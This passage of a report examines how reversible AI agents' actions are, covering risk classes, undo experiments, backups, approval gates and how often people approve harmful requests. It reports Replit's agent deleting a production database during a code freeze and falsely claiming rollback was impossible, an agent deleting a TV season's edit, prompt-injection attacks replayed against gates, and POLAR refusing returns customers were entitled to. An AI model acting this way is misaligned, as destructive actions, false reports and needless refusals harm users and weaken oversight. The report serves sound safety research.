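
They then compared the labels with two other sets of judgements. One came from the tools' developers, who can attach hints to an MCP tool. A hint can mark a tool as read-only, as destructive, or as "open-world", which means that it deals with systems outside its own. Waghmare and Sufi translated read-only tools to R0 and other open-world tools to R4. Of the rest, they translated destructive tools to R3 and harmless ones to R1. They could make this comparison for 481 tools. The other judgements came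 from Sufi, who reviewed 150 tools with AI assistance and gave a rating to 148. The table counts how often each agreed with the original label:

| Original label | Tools | Agreement with developers' hints | Agreement with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 280 of 303 | 28 of 34 |
| R1 | 31 | 7 of 28 | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | 18 | 0 of 13 | 5 of 16 |
| R3 | 39 | 3 of 39 | 11 of 33 |
| R4 | 115 | 73 of 98 | 30 of 34 |
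| All | 536 | 363 of 481 | 75 of 148 |

Agreement is good at the two ends of the scale and poor in the middle. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, because no combination of hints translates to R2, so all 13 tools labelled R2 had to differ. The hints gave a different class for 118 tools, higher for 85 and lower for 33. In 81 of the 85 cases the hints led to R4, which happens whenever a developer marks a tool as open-world and not read-only. This rule is crude, which probably explains many of these differences. The ten tools that developers marked as read-only but Waghmare and Sufi labelled R4 are more worrying, because if the labels are right, a developer who relied on the hints would let these tools run freely.

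The table's 75% and 51% figures measure how often two judgements agree. They don't measure accuracy, because nobody has established the right answers for these tools. When two judgements differ, at least one must be wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Both can also be wrong when they agree. For example, one AI suggestion in the review rated a browser search tool R0 because it did not account for an option to write the results to a file, and a second judge could easily make the same mistake.

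The reviewer, Sufi, was also not independent, since he co-wrote the paper and approved the AI's proposals in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. The choice of tools lowers the agreement figure, because Waghmare and Sufi included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, which gives the classes that are hardest to judge far more weight. If each class counted in proportion to its number of tools in the full set, the same ratings would give about 74% agreement instead of 51%.

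Waghmare and Sufi also ran 738 checks of the rules that adjust a class for particular arguments, and the classifier passed all of them. Because the expected answers came from the same rules, these checks show only that the classifier follows the rules as written. Measuring its accuracy would require running the tools and trying to reverse what they did. Waghmare and Sufi did this for a few tools in their recovery experiments, and in one case they found a condition that an R1 label had left out.

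The disagreements are still useful because in 67 of the 73 cases, the reviewer chose a higher class than the original label. He raised 30 of the 31 R1 tools, usually because he made different assumptions about who might see the change or who could reverse it. R1 matters most for the first branch of the safety argument, in which oversight lets an action run and undoes it later. A developer would be unwise to rely on any R1 label without checking it on their own systems. Only 31 of the 536 tools have this label, so checking each one by hand is feasible.

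### Estimating reversibility from experience

Before researchers wrote classes for agents' tools, some tried to have machines work out reversibility for themselves. Most of this work was in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. A robot that learns this way must return to its starting position after every attempt, and if it falls off a ledge, a person has to fetch it. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies together, where a policy is a learned way of choosing actions. One policy did the task and the other returned the robot to the start. Before each action *a* in a state *s*, the system checked that

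*Q*<sub>reset</sub>(*s*, *a*) > *Q*<sub>min</sub>

The left-hand side estimates how well the return policy would do after the action. If the return policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 for failing, this estimate is the probability of getting back. When the estimate was below a threshold, the system refused the action and began the return at once. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of manual resets by 78% without making the task take longer.

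The method learns which states are irreversible partly by entering them. Eysenbach and colleagues treat a state as irreversible after the return policy has failed a set number of times, although the policy may not have learned the way back yet. This is acceptable in a simulator, which a person can restart. But an agent that had to send emails to learn that it could not recall them would do the damage while learning.

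Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked at a weakness that also affects the R0 to R4 classes. A simple way to discourage permanent changes is to penalise an agent when it can no longer reach the earlier state. But the penalty is then the same whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred, so an agent that has to break one has no reason to spare the others. R4 has the same limitation, since it covers both an email that reveals one address and an email with the full customer list attached. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how many possible states the agent has closed off:

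*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ<sub>*x*</sub> max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the state used for comparison, |*S*| is the number of possible states, and *R*(*s*; *x*) is how easily the agent can reach state *x* from *s*. Suppose that only the vases in a room can change, each from intact to broken, and that *R* is 1 for a state the agent can reach and 0 otherwise. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so breaking *k* vases gives a penalty of 1 − 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. The penalty is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten, so it barely distinguishes ten broken vases from a hundred. It measures only lost possibilities, so a developer still has to estimate separately how bad a mistake is.

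The choice of comparison state matters too. An agent penalized for making the starting state unreachable has a reason to stop other people from changing things. In one test, such a penalty led an agent to take a dish off a sushi conveyor before a customer could eat it. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. They tested their measure only in small grid worlds, and listing every possible state of a company's computer systems would be very hard.

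*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret et al., 2021) presents an easier way to detect irreversible changes, using the order of events. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) illustrates the idea with a glass and a rubber ball. A glass that falls from a table is always whole before it is broken, but a ball bounces back up, so a recording contains "high" before "low" about as often as the reverse. A neural network can learn to put pairs of events in order without any labels, and if it assigns a very high probability to one order, the change between the events is probably irreversible.

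The mathematics supports one direction of this inference. Let φ be the probability that the agent, behaving as it normally does, returns to the state it was in before an action. Let φ̄ be the probability that the earlier state comes second when someone picks a moment in each state at random. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

φ̄ ≥ φ/2

so if φ̄ is close to zero, φ must be close to zero as well. But φ depends on the agent's habits. If the shop's staff never restore old drafts, the new wording always follows the old, and a perfectly reversible edit looks permanent. The opposite mistake is possible as well, and it is more dangerous. If staff regularly delete messages from a shared channel, the channel keeps returning to its earlier state and posting looks reversible, although outsiders have read the messages. The network can learn only from what the records contain.

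*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the 2021 method for judging reversibility within a fixed stretch of time and for applying one threshold to every situation. Irreversible actions can also be hard to detect because they are rare. Ferret reports that they make up only about 1% of actions in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, so the network sees few examples of them. Some reversible pushes also look permanent because undoing them takes a long detour, 17 actions in one example.

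Declared classes are better suited to a safety case because they do not have to be learned from accidents, and because a reviewer can read the reason for each one and dispute it. A person or an AI model still has to get each declaration right.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

Irreversible actions seem to be about as rare among real agents' tool calls as they are in Sokoban. Anthropic had its model Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which customers use to run agents they design. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, 21% of the tools carry the R4 label. That is compatible with the 0.8% figure, which counts calls rather than tools, because an agent with access to an email tool may spend most of its time reading and editing files.

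Because this share is so small, modest classification errors make a large difference. If Claude wrongly flagged 0.4% of the reversible calls, about half of the 0.8% would be false alarms. If it missed half of the irreversible calls, the true share would be about 1.6%. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its staff from inspecting the customers' calls.

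The sample also limits how well the figure describes any particular agent. Claude judged one call at a time, so it could not have recognised when two deletions, each harmless alone, together caused a permanent loss. Some calls came from tests with nothing real at stake, and Anthropic could not separate these from real use. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls, and a long coding run with hundreds of file edits counted for far more than a short exchange with a customer. The share for a support agent that answers emails all day could be many times higher. The data is from late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic expected agents to move into areas with higher stakes.

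Even if 0.8% is exactly right, an agent that makes 100 calls has a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action, assuming the calls are independent. Most of these actions will be things the user wanted, such as a correct email to the right customer, but the 0.8% figure doesn't measure how bad the wrong ones would be. In a 2026 engineering post, Anthropic divides the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic says better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the possible damage keeps growing as agents gain more access.

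The shop's invented figures show how uneven the damage can be. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 calls, eight of them irreversible. Only one of those eight could send the customer list to a stranger, which would cost £2 million, while a mistake in any of the other 999 calls would cost £50. If every call is equally likely to go wrong, that one call accounts for about 98% of the expected loss.

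## Testing whether an undo works

An R1 label is a prediction that someone could undo the action. The best evidence for it is a successful undo, because agents and people are both unreliable when they judge this from memory.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent told Lemkin that rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin later found that rollback did work, according to a 19 July post quoted in a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

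Replit's quick-start documentation already stated that rollback includes database changes, as The Stack pointed out. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), a Replit spokesperson says that the agent "hallucinated" and that Replit now makes it search the documentation. Replit's chief executive also announced separate databases for development and production, according to Fortune (2025). Searching the documentation should improve the agent's answers, but the owner still has to trust the agent's reading of it. If Lemkin had rolled back a test copy of the app beforehand, he would have known whether rollback restored the database. SaaStr also recommends recovery procedures that someone has verified without relying on the AI.

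According to the documentation, rollback discards everything done since the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. Waghmare and Sufi therefore ask for more than an undo command before an agent may act alone. They require saved state, the authority to restore it, no irreversible effects on outsiders, a recovery procedure that has passed a test, and protection during recovery for work people have done since the mistake. Their experiments show why the last two requirements matter.

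### Restoring a file over a colleague's edit

In the first experiment, a test program saved a copy of a text file before the agent edited it, and in some runs a colleague then edited the file too. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways to remove the agent's edit. The simplest puts the saved copy back regardless. A more careful method does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to separate the agent's change from the colleague's. They tried each method on four variants of the file, and all four gave the same result:

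| What the colleague did | Put the saved copy back | Put it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Defers | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Edited the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Defers | Defers |

Deferring here means leaving the file alone until a person decides. This protects the colleague's work but takes time. If the shop's on-call person has to make a second decision and again takes 15 minutes, the worst-case response time grows from 23 minutes to 38. The database keeps a customer record's old values for only 40 minutes.

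### Git, databases and browser tabs

Programmers use Git to record changes to their code as commits. A documented way to undo the latest commit is a "soft reset", which steps back one commit and leaves the files as they are. This worked in the ordinary case. When a merge of two lines of work was pending, the reset restored the files and the history but lost the markers Git uses to track a merge in progress. The R1 label for this tool had left out that condition. The result was worse when a colleague had made a commit after the agent's. The reset then removed the colleague's commit from the end of the history and kept the agent's, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. Checking that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this by blocking the undo.

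The database tests used SQLite, a small database program. If the agent creates a table by mistake, deleting the table usually undoes it. But if a colleague has added a row to the table in the meantime, deleting the table also deletes that row. The database then matches its original state, so a test that only compares the database before the mistake and after the undo would pass this undo. When the agent had changed one row and a colleague another, restoring only the agent's row kept the colleague's work but left the database different from its original state, so the same test would fail this good undo. A useful test therefore has to check both that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there.

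The method that restored the single row would suit the shop. Suppose the agent has overwritten a customer's phone number. The repair restores the old number only if the record still contains the number the agent wrote. If a colleague has corrected it since, the repair leaves the correction in place. The database's ROLLBACK command would not have helped, because the tool had made its changes final before it reported back.

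Whether a draft survives the closing of a browser tab depended on both the browser and the editor. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into several kinds of form, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own restore function:

| Kind of editor | Chromium and Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Full draft | Nothing |
| Rich-text editor, nothing saved | Nothing | Nothing |
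| Plain text box that saves every change locally | Full draft | Full draft |
| Plain text box that saved only the first edit | Full draft | First edit only |

The browsers were automated differently, so the differences may not come from the browsers alone. A developer who wants to rely on draft recovery should test the combination that staff use.

All of these tests used made-up files and drafts on local machines, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to probe particular claims. A failure that occurred four times out of four is repeatable under those conditions, but we can't infer from that how common it is. The colleague had also always finished editing before the recovery began, so the experiments did not test what happens if someone saves a change between the check and the restoration, as could happen in a busy workplace.

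### Sagas

An agent's mistake often consists of several steps. Database researchers faced a similar problem with transactions that ran for hours and held on to data that other users needed. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such a transaction into shorter ones, T<sub>1</sub> to T<sub>n</sub>, and letting other users work in between. Each step has a compensating step, so T<sub>1</sub> has C<sub>1</sub>, and so on. If the saga fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

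T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, …, T<sub>*j*</sub>, C<sub>*j*</sub>, …, C<sub>2</sub>, C<sub>1</sub>

The sequence of undo steps matters because later actions may depend on earlier ones. Suppose the shop's agent creates an order for a replacement kettle, reserves the kettle and books a courier. If the shop cancels the order first, the courier may still turn up for a parcel that no longer belongs to any order. It is safer to cancel the courier, release the kettle and then cancel the order.

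Other people can act on what they see between the steps of a saga. Another customer may have gone elsewhere because the last kettle was reserved, and releasing it won't bring that customer back. A saga therefore offers compensation, not exact restoration. Its guarantee also applies to sequences that stop partway. If a harmful plan succeeds at every step, nothing starts the compensation until oversight detects the harm.

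*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. It logs the agent's actions and, when a task becomes unrecoverable, uses the log to reverse them, latest first. The agent's language model does not have to work out what to undo, which removes one source of error. *Planarian* (2026) saves snapshots of the agent's own machine and records compensating actions for changes elsewhere. According to a comparison of such systems in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), this works only if the compensating actions exist and succeed. If each of five compensating steps works 98% of the time, independently of the others, all five work only about 90% of the time. A developer should test each compensating action in difficult conditions, for example when the courier has already collected the parcel.

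### How far to roll back

*Revisable by Design*, from April 2026, examines how much of its work an agent should undo when a user changes the instructions partway through a task. Someone who has just noticed a harmful action faces much the same question. The paper classes actions as reversible, compensable, irreversible or "idempotent". Idempotent actions, as the paper uses the term, change nothing outside the agent. Its example of a compensable action is sending an email, because the agent can follow it with a correction. That is reasonable if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but not if it disclosed an address.

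The paper's first proposition gives the cost of dealing with an action that conflicts with the new instructions. The cost is zero for an idempotent action and equals the cost of the exact inverse for a reversible one. A compensable action has an unavoidable cost, and an irreversible one makes it impossible to satisfy the new instructions in full. Each case follows almost directly from the definitions, so the proposition organises the problem more than it adds a new result. Its practical advice is still good: once the agent has acted, a better model cannot lower these costs, but better tools, such as a payment service with a cancel function, can.

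According to a weaker corollary, if half of an agent's tools are compensable or irreversible, at least half of its actions will on average have unavoidable costs. This isn't necessarily true of an agent that has such tools but spends nearly all its time editing drafts.

The paper then gives a rule for where to roll back to. Suppose the agent has taken *n* steps, keeps the first *k* and undoes the rest. The total cost is

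cost(*k*) = compensation(*k*) + discarded work(*k*)

Let step *i* be the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. The rule is to keep everything before it, so *k* = *i* − 1. If the agent kept more, the conflict would remain, and if it kept less, it would pay to undo steps that were fine. The proof that this is the cheapest choice needs three assumptions:

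- The kept steps fit the new instructions exactly when all the compensable and irreversible actions among them do.
- Rolling back further never makes compensation cheaper.
- Rolling back further never reduces the amount of discarded work.

The proof assumes that both costs strictly increase the further the agent rolls back. Under the weaker assumptions the paper states, the rule still finds a cheapest point, though other points may cost the same. The paper acknowledges that discounts can break the second assumption, for example if a supplier charges less to cancel a whole booking than to cancel part of it.

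The first assumption is the most worrying for safety because it leaves out reversible actions. Suppose the agent overwrites the wrong customer's record at step 3 and sends a wrong email at step 9. The rule keeps the first eight steps, so the record stays wrong, although it would have been easy to fix. A developer who adapts the rule to catch harm should look for harmful actions of every class. The rule also undoes everything after the chosen point. If one wrong refund came before twenty correct ones, the agent would reverse all 21. Reversing only the wrong one would take less work, but the proof does not cover that option.

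The paper tests the rule on StreamBench, a benchmark of three simulated jobs such as planning an event. Each job takes 12 to 15 steps, and the user's change always contradicts the first compensable action, right after the agent has taken it. The main experiment used the model DeepSeek-V3, with 144 runs per method, and a separate instance of DeepSeek's model scored the outcomes from 1 to 5:

| Method | Average score | Steps discarded |
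|---|---|---|
| Agent knows the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Roll back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Tell the agent about the change but undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 |

The difference in score between the rule and a full restart could be due to chance, but the rule discarded far less work. Much of that saving comes from the timing, because a change that arrives one step after the conflict leaves only about one step to discard. Overseers may notice harm much later. In a separate simulation with a scripted stand-in for the model, when changes came after all the compensable and irreversible actions, the rule discarded 2.10 steps on average, compared with 7.67 for a restart.

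The rule also didn't improve quality consistently. When only half of the tools were idempotent or reversible, undoing nothing scored slightly higher than the rule (2.96 against 2.84), and when only a quarter were, the two tied at 2.92. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule scored 2.07 and ignoring the change scored 2.08. Since all the tools were simulated, the results don't show whether compensation would work with a real airline or bank.

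### Restoring the agent's memory

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's conversation and working state, so that an operator can rewind the agent after a crash. Rewinding the agent doesn't undo its effects on outside services. Suppose the shop's agent issues a £40 refund and crashes, and the framework restores it to a checkpoint from before the refund. The agent has no record of the refund, so it issues a second one.

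Payment services often guard against this by ignoring a repeated request that has the same reference number. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ACRFence* that this protection works only if the caller repeats the request exactly. After a restoration, a language model writes the request again and may give it a new reference number, so the service treats it as a new payment. In their tests with a simulated bank, all ten restorations led to a duplicate payment, and ten runs without a restoration led to none. Restoring the agent's memory can also make a used one-time approval look unused, so the service that accepts approvals needs its own record of which ones have been used.

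The experiment was small and used one model, but Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated calls and similar problems in 12 agent frameworks. Google warns in the documentation for its framework that rewinding cannot undo external effects. Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible effects outside the agent's memory and checking new requests against it after a restoration, though they had not yet built this. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) has since measured how five frameworks behave when resuming from a checkpoint, and offers a fix.

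*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's environment as well as its context, which helps with files on the agent's own machine. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares recovery systems from 2026, and none of them removes the need to check what outside services have already done. After a restoration, the shop should ask the payment provider whether the refund went through before letting the agent try again. Research on rollback is still limited. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism.

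### Backups and expiry dates

A backup doesn't help if it disappears along with the original, as nearly happened to PocketOS. Railway's guide to the Postgres database program, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, therefore recommends keeping a scheduled copy in separate storage. Its example puts that storage in the same Railway project, where an agent with an account-wide token might be able to reach it too. Storage at another company, under credentials the agent never has, is safer.

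Backups can also fail. In autumn 2026 the makers of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige* lost the finished edit of a season weeks before its planned release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cites a report in the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent deleted the files. The broadcaster, TV4, blames "the human factor" but accepts that the backup system failed. The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the season again. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that this will take hundreds of people and has delayed the release from November to 2027.

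Even good backups expire. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. Suppose an agent corrupts some records just before a daily backup is due. The newest clean copy is then almost a day old, and Railway will delete it about five days after the mistake. If the shop notices after that, it may have to restore a weekly copy from up to seven days before the mistake or, after another few weeks, a monthly one. Each step back to an older copy loses more of the shop's legitimate work. Restoring a backup also deletes any newer ones, so someone who picks too old a copy cannot then switch to a newer one.

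Railway's point-in-time recovery avoids some of these problems. It stores a continuous record of changes and can rebuild the database as it was at any moment in roughly the last four weeks. The rebuilt database appears beside the live one, so the shop can copy back only the damaged rows and keep everything else. The owner has to turn this on in advance, because it cannot restore anything from before its first backup.

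Railway calls a backup that nobody has restored "unverified" and recommends a regular drill. The owner restores a copy into a scratch database, compares it with the live one, and records how long the restoration took and how old the copy was. The restoration time is part of the correction time *C*, and the copy's age is the amount of recent work that the restoration would lose. The person who would be on call should run the drill with the access they would have in an emergency, because a restoration by the chief engineer is poor evidence that anyone else can do it.

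## Requiring approval before irreversible actions

Recovery drills don't help with an email that discloses one customer's address to another. The recovery window *W* for this action is zero, so the shop has to stop such emails before the agent sends them. The usual tool is a *gate*, a check that an action must pass before it runs.

An approval gate holds the email until a reviewer has judged it, so a review that takes 15 minutes only delays the email by 15 minutes. Without the gate, the email would leave at once, and the shop would detect and judge it too late to stop it. If eight of the agent's 1,000 calls are irreversible and each waits 15 minutes, the delays add up to two hours. A few of these delays may do harm, for example if the email tells a customer that the courier is ten minutes away. But most of the shop's emails can wait, and a late one does far less harm than a leaked customer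 list.

This works only if the gate recognises the dangerous call and the reviewer then judges it correctly. Let *g* be the share of harmful irreversible calls that the gate lets through without review, and *h* the share of the reviewed ones that the reviewer wrongly approves. The share that runs anyway is

*g* + (1 − *g*) × *h*

If *g* is 10% and *h* is 20%, then 28% of the harmful calls run. Giving the reviewer more time helps only if it lowers *h*.

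### From proposed call to execution

Suppose the agent tries to email a spreadsheet to a customer. A classifier first labels the call R4 (irreversible). The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends fixed rules for this step. A language model can assist, but the rules should determine the class, because a customer's message might contain text that causes the model to label the attachment harmless.

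A policy then sets what happens to each class. Waghmare and Sufi suggest letting R0 and R1 calls run, and notifying the owner after each R1 call. R2 calls need approval unless they fit within a budget the owner has already agreed, such as refunds of up to £50. Every R3 call needs its own approval. An R4 call should never run on the agent's authority alone, although a person can authorise it. The gate that Waghmare and Sufi tested is simpler. It asks for approval of every R2, R3 or R4 call and leaves the rest to whatever rules the agent's software already applies.

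The request now goes to a reviewer, who may be a person or another AI model. If the reviewer approves, the system should run exactly what the reviewer saw, because otherwise the agent could swap the spreadsheet after the approval. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, propose a gate that checks the call again if any of its details change after the review. Similarly, according to *Auto-review*, part of OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, a user who overrules a denial approves only one retry of that exact action, and the retry still goes through review. The shop's data can also change during the wait. If a colleague refunds the customer while the agent's refund is waiting for approval, the approved call would refund the customer a second time, so the gate should check the order again just before it releases the money.

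In case nobody answers an approval request, AWS recommends a time limit, then a second reviewer, and finally a safe default, which is usually to block the action. Blocking is the right default for an irreversible action because the shop can still send a blocked email later but can't retrieve one it has sent. The agent also needs to know why it is blocked. OpenAI reports timeouts to Codex separately from denials and tells it that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. After a denial, OpenAI tells Codex not to pursue the same result by another route.

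The system should stop an agent that keeps attempting denied actions. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second AI model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it stops after three denials in a row or 20 in a session and asks the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the process. Stopping a task halfway can leave problems behind, such as a kettle still reserved for a cancelled order, so the shop should also plan the clean-up.

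### Whether the gate stops the right calls

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how well different gates would recognise attacks by replaying 2,158 recorded agent runs, of which 949 contained hidden instructions and 1,209 were harmless. The runs came from two public benchmarks and all used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. AgentDojo hides malicious instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an agent reads, and τ²-bench simulates customer service.

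The attack succeeded in 47 of the 949 runs. In 29 of these, Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action that carried it out, and they left the other 18 out of the comparison. They then counted how often each gate would have paused:

| Gate asks for approval of | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Pauses in the 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Writes but not reads | 18 | 1,895 |
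| Actions that the session-aware gate puts in R2 to R4 | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with web fetches treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

Once the agent has read something, the session-aware gate requires approval for any call that could send data outside. It paused all 29 attack actions, 11 more than the simple read/write rule, and added only nine pauses in the harmless runs.

All 11 extra catches depend on treating a web fetch as a possible leak. That precaution is reasonable, but the result is weak evidence about attacks that use other channels. The small number of extra pauses may not carry over to other agents either. A research agent that reads private files and then browses the web all day would trigger far more than nine, unless its owner kept a good list of approved sites.

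Sorting the writes by reversibility did not reduce interruptions, since the read/write rule and the session-aware gate both paused about 1.57 times per harmless run. The high-severity gate paused 43% less often than the read/write rule but missed 20 of the 29 attacks. A pause also stops an attack only if a reviewer then rejects the action, and the replay had no reviewers, so it did not test whether they would have approved attacks by mistake. It also kept counting after each pause, although a refusal might have changed what the agent did next.

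Sometimes nothing in a tool call reveals that it would cause harm. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only someone who knows where the report's contents came from can see the violation. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a test without human reviewers. When it also blocked what it detected, the share of harmful effects that went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. The monitor also blocks calls with incomplete records, which is sensible for irreversible actions because a missing record doesn't show that a file is safe.

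### Refusing without asking

POLAR, a program by Kang and colleagues, decides without a reviewer whether to allow a call. It looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the call and scores the sequence by its weakest step. It refuses the call if the score is below 0.80 or if its hand-written rules yield no complete sequence. It never runs the undo steps, so a high score is only a prediction that they would work.

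In tests of six models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, POLAR raised the average reward, a measure of task success, in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. The two models that did best on airline tasks without the gate lost reward in five of their six combinations. Kang and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation that a weak agent may propose so many wrong changes that refusing them helps, while a strong agent mostly proposes what the customer wanted. They also warn that plotting the gains against the starting scores can mislead, because the starting scores are also used to calculate the gains.

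Neither the reward nor the record of refusals shows how much harm POLAR prevented. POLAR refused 1,745 actions in these tests, but nobody labelled them as harmful or harmless. In retail, it most often refused returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers are entitled to request.

One of Kang and colleagues' checks suggests that the search for an undo may contribute little. On airline tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, they removed so many of the program's rules that it refused nearly every change. This version raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full program in the same set of tests. The difference could easily be due to chance, but if refusing almost everything scores as well, the reward is no reason to prefer the full program.

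A shop that refused every return would soon lose its customers, so it would do better to ask for approval when a score is low rather than refuse the return. POLAR has a mode that does this, but Kang and colleagues withheld its results because their archived figures conflict.

### How often people approve harmful actions

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to an Anthropic engineering post published by early April 2026, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August. Neither figure measures what share of harmful requests users approve. If 3% of requests were harmful and users refused exactly those, they would approve 97% of requests without missing a harmful one. Measuring misses requires knowing which requests are harmful, and the easiest way to know is to plant them.

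Anthropic tested whether people block dangerous commands when asked for approval. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

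The artificial setting could have pushed the testers' result in either direction. Mistakes in the test environment had no consequences for them, which may have made them careless. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and the planted commands were obviously dangerous, both of which should have helped. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this comparison, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. However, Anthropic's earlier measurements on ordinary work make indiscriminate blocking an unlikely explanation for the 89%.

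Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and an agent that doesn't stop for approval gets more done. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Still, the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the classifier, and the setting alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

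Anthropic also cites data from real sessions as support. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because an AI model graded the harm and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

Two studies from outside the company found that people do better than 13.6%, though not well enough for anyone to rely on them alone. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people who don't work in software to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day, in a session that took about 11 minutes on average. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions. Hossain and colleagues gave 80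 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and varied how much the approval prompt showed. The table sets these results beside Anthropic's:

| Study and prompt | Reviewers | Bad requests per person | Wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code prompt | 1,053 | 1 in a whole session | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description of the action | 20 | 6 of 12 | 55.0% |
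| Yan, plain description of the action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 40.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log of earlier steps | 20 | 6 of 12 | 32.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined consequence stated | 20 | 6 of 12 | 24.2% |

Some of the bad requests were worse than others. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few would mind. Only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the phone call lowers the 40.3% figure to about 32%.

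People may also check requests more carefully when harmful ones are common. Harmful requests made up between a third and a half of all requests in the two outside studies, but Anthropic's study had only one per session, sometimes after 50 or more ordinary prompts. The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate this effect. Still, harmful actions are rare in normal use, so developers should be wary of results from tests in which half the requests are harmful.

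Better prompts seem to help. Hossain and colleagues' best version quotes the user's original instruction, shows the exact action, and states the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps. For the auditor's report, it explains that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement over the short description came from the added information, since the full log contained the same facts. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance. The median decision took 33 seconds with this prompt, compared with 16 for the short description, which is a small delay before sending an email that nobody can recall. People also approved slightly fewer of the harmless requests (85.8%, down from 91.7%).

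The prompt did not help when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 requests with the consequence stated and seven of 30 with the log.

### Too many requests

Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

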